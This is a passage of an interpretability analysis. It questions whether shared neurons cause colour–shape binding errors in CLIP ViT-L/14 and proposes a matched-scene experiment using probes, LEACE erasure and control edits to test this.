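None of the experiments removes or changes a property, in the pictures or in the encoder, so they can't show that shared units cause binding errors. Aravindan and colleagues recognise much of this. They describe the link between $S$ and the other measures as "a weak correlation that warrants further investigation", note that they studied only one model, and suggest looking for a more direct causal link in future work. In their abstract, however, they make a stronger claim, that superposition "directly hinders" the encoder's ability to represent combinations.

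Their data support some narrower claims. The pictures that most activate some MLP outputs in CLIP ViT-L/14 contain certain shapes, colours or positions unusually often. For the sixteen properties, the total response of the selected units is weakly related to the distances between centroids. Each block has 1,024 outputs and only sixteen properties are labelled, so the experiment can't show that CLIP lacked room to represent those properties separately, although CLIP must also represent many properties that the dataset leaves out.

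The probes described earlier could recover which colour belonged to which object from CLIP's image embeddings, but comparing those embeddings with captions mostly failed to. Uselis and colleagues offer a competing explanation for these binding failures. They argue that CLIP builds object vectors from colours and shapes in a complicated way that varies between combinations. The image and text encoders therefore probably learn different rules and disagree about new combinations. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on enough combinations, binding did extend to new ones, and these models used multiplicative interactions between properties. A unit that responds to colour and shape together might therefore help with binding.

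### An experiment that could decide it

The test should use matched scenes. Let scene $A$ contain a red square and a blue circle, and scene $B$ a blue square and a red circle, with the objects equal in area and their positions varied independently of their colours. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the image embeddings and $t_A$ and $t_B$ the embeddings of the right captions, the two margins in favour of the right captions add up to

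$$\frac{(x_A - x_B)\cdot(t_A - t_B)}{\tau}$$

If an encoder represents only which shapes and colours are present, then $x_A = x_B$ and this sum is zero. A general preference for one caption also cancels out.

Researchers would first measure how many of the 98,304 hidden neurons are shared between colour and shape, using pictures of single objects and changing one property at a time. A neuron counts as shared if it responds both to a change of colour and to a change of shape. Testing all combinations of the two properties would also separate neurons that respond to either property from those that respond only to a combination.

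Next, a linear probe would predict the colour of the square on combinations not seen in training. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) compares the class token and pooled averages with the full set of patch vectors. The same comparison here would show whether binding is lost when the encoder summarises the picture. Probes in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reached 82.9% on CLIP ViT-L, 10.3 points above their baseline. An untrained encoder is an essential control, because in a test on rendered scenes by Uselis and colleagues, a probe scored 98% with CLIP and 90% with a random model.

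The erasure should separate shape from colour without removing either from the encoder. One way is to split the shared neurons into two halves and use LEACE to erase shape from one half and colour from the other. Each half then carries linear information about only one property. As a control, the researchers would make edits of the same size to neurons with little sharing, and they would also check that CLIP can still recognise single colours and shapes.

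Researchers should edit many neurons at once, because later layers can make up for a change. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only the contributions that reach the output through later attention layers, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair by later layers.

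The researchers could also check that the probe and the margin can detect a change in binding by subtracting one object's vector from the final embedding and adding another's. Uselis and colleagues did this with the scenes of simple shapes, and a probe gave the answer for the edited scene 98% of the time.

If shared neurons cause the failures, separating the properties should raise the summed margin and make CLIP choose the right caption more often. The control edits should have little effect. If the margin stays near zero but the probe can recover the square's colour from the final embedding, the comparison with captions is the more likely cause of the failures. If the probe succeeds only on the patches, the encoder probably loses the binding when it condenses them into one vector.
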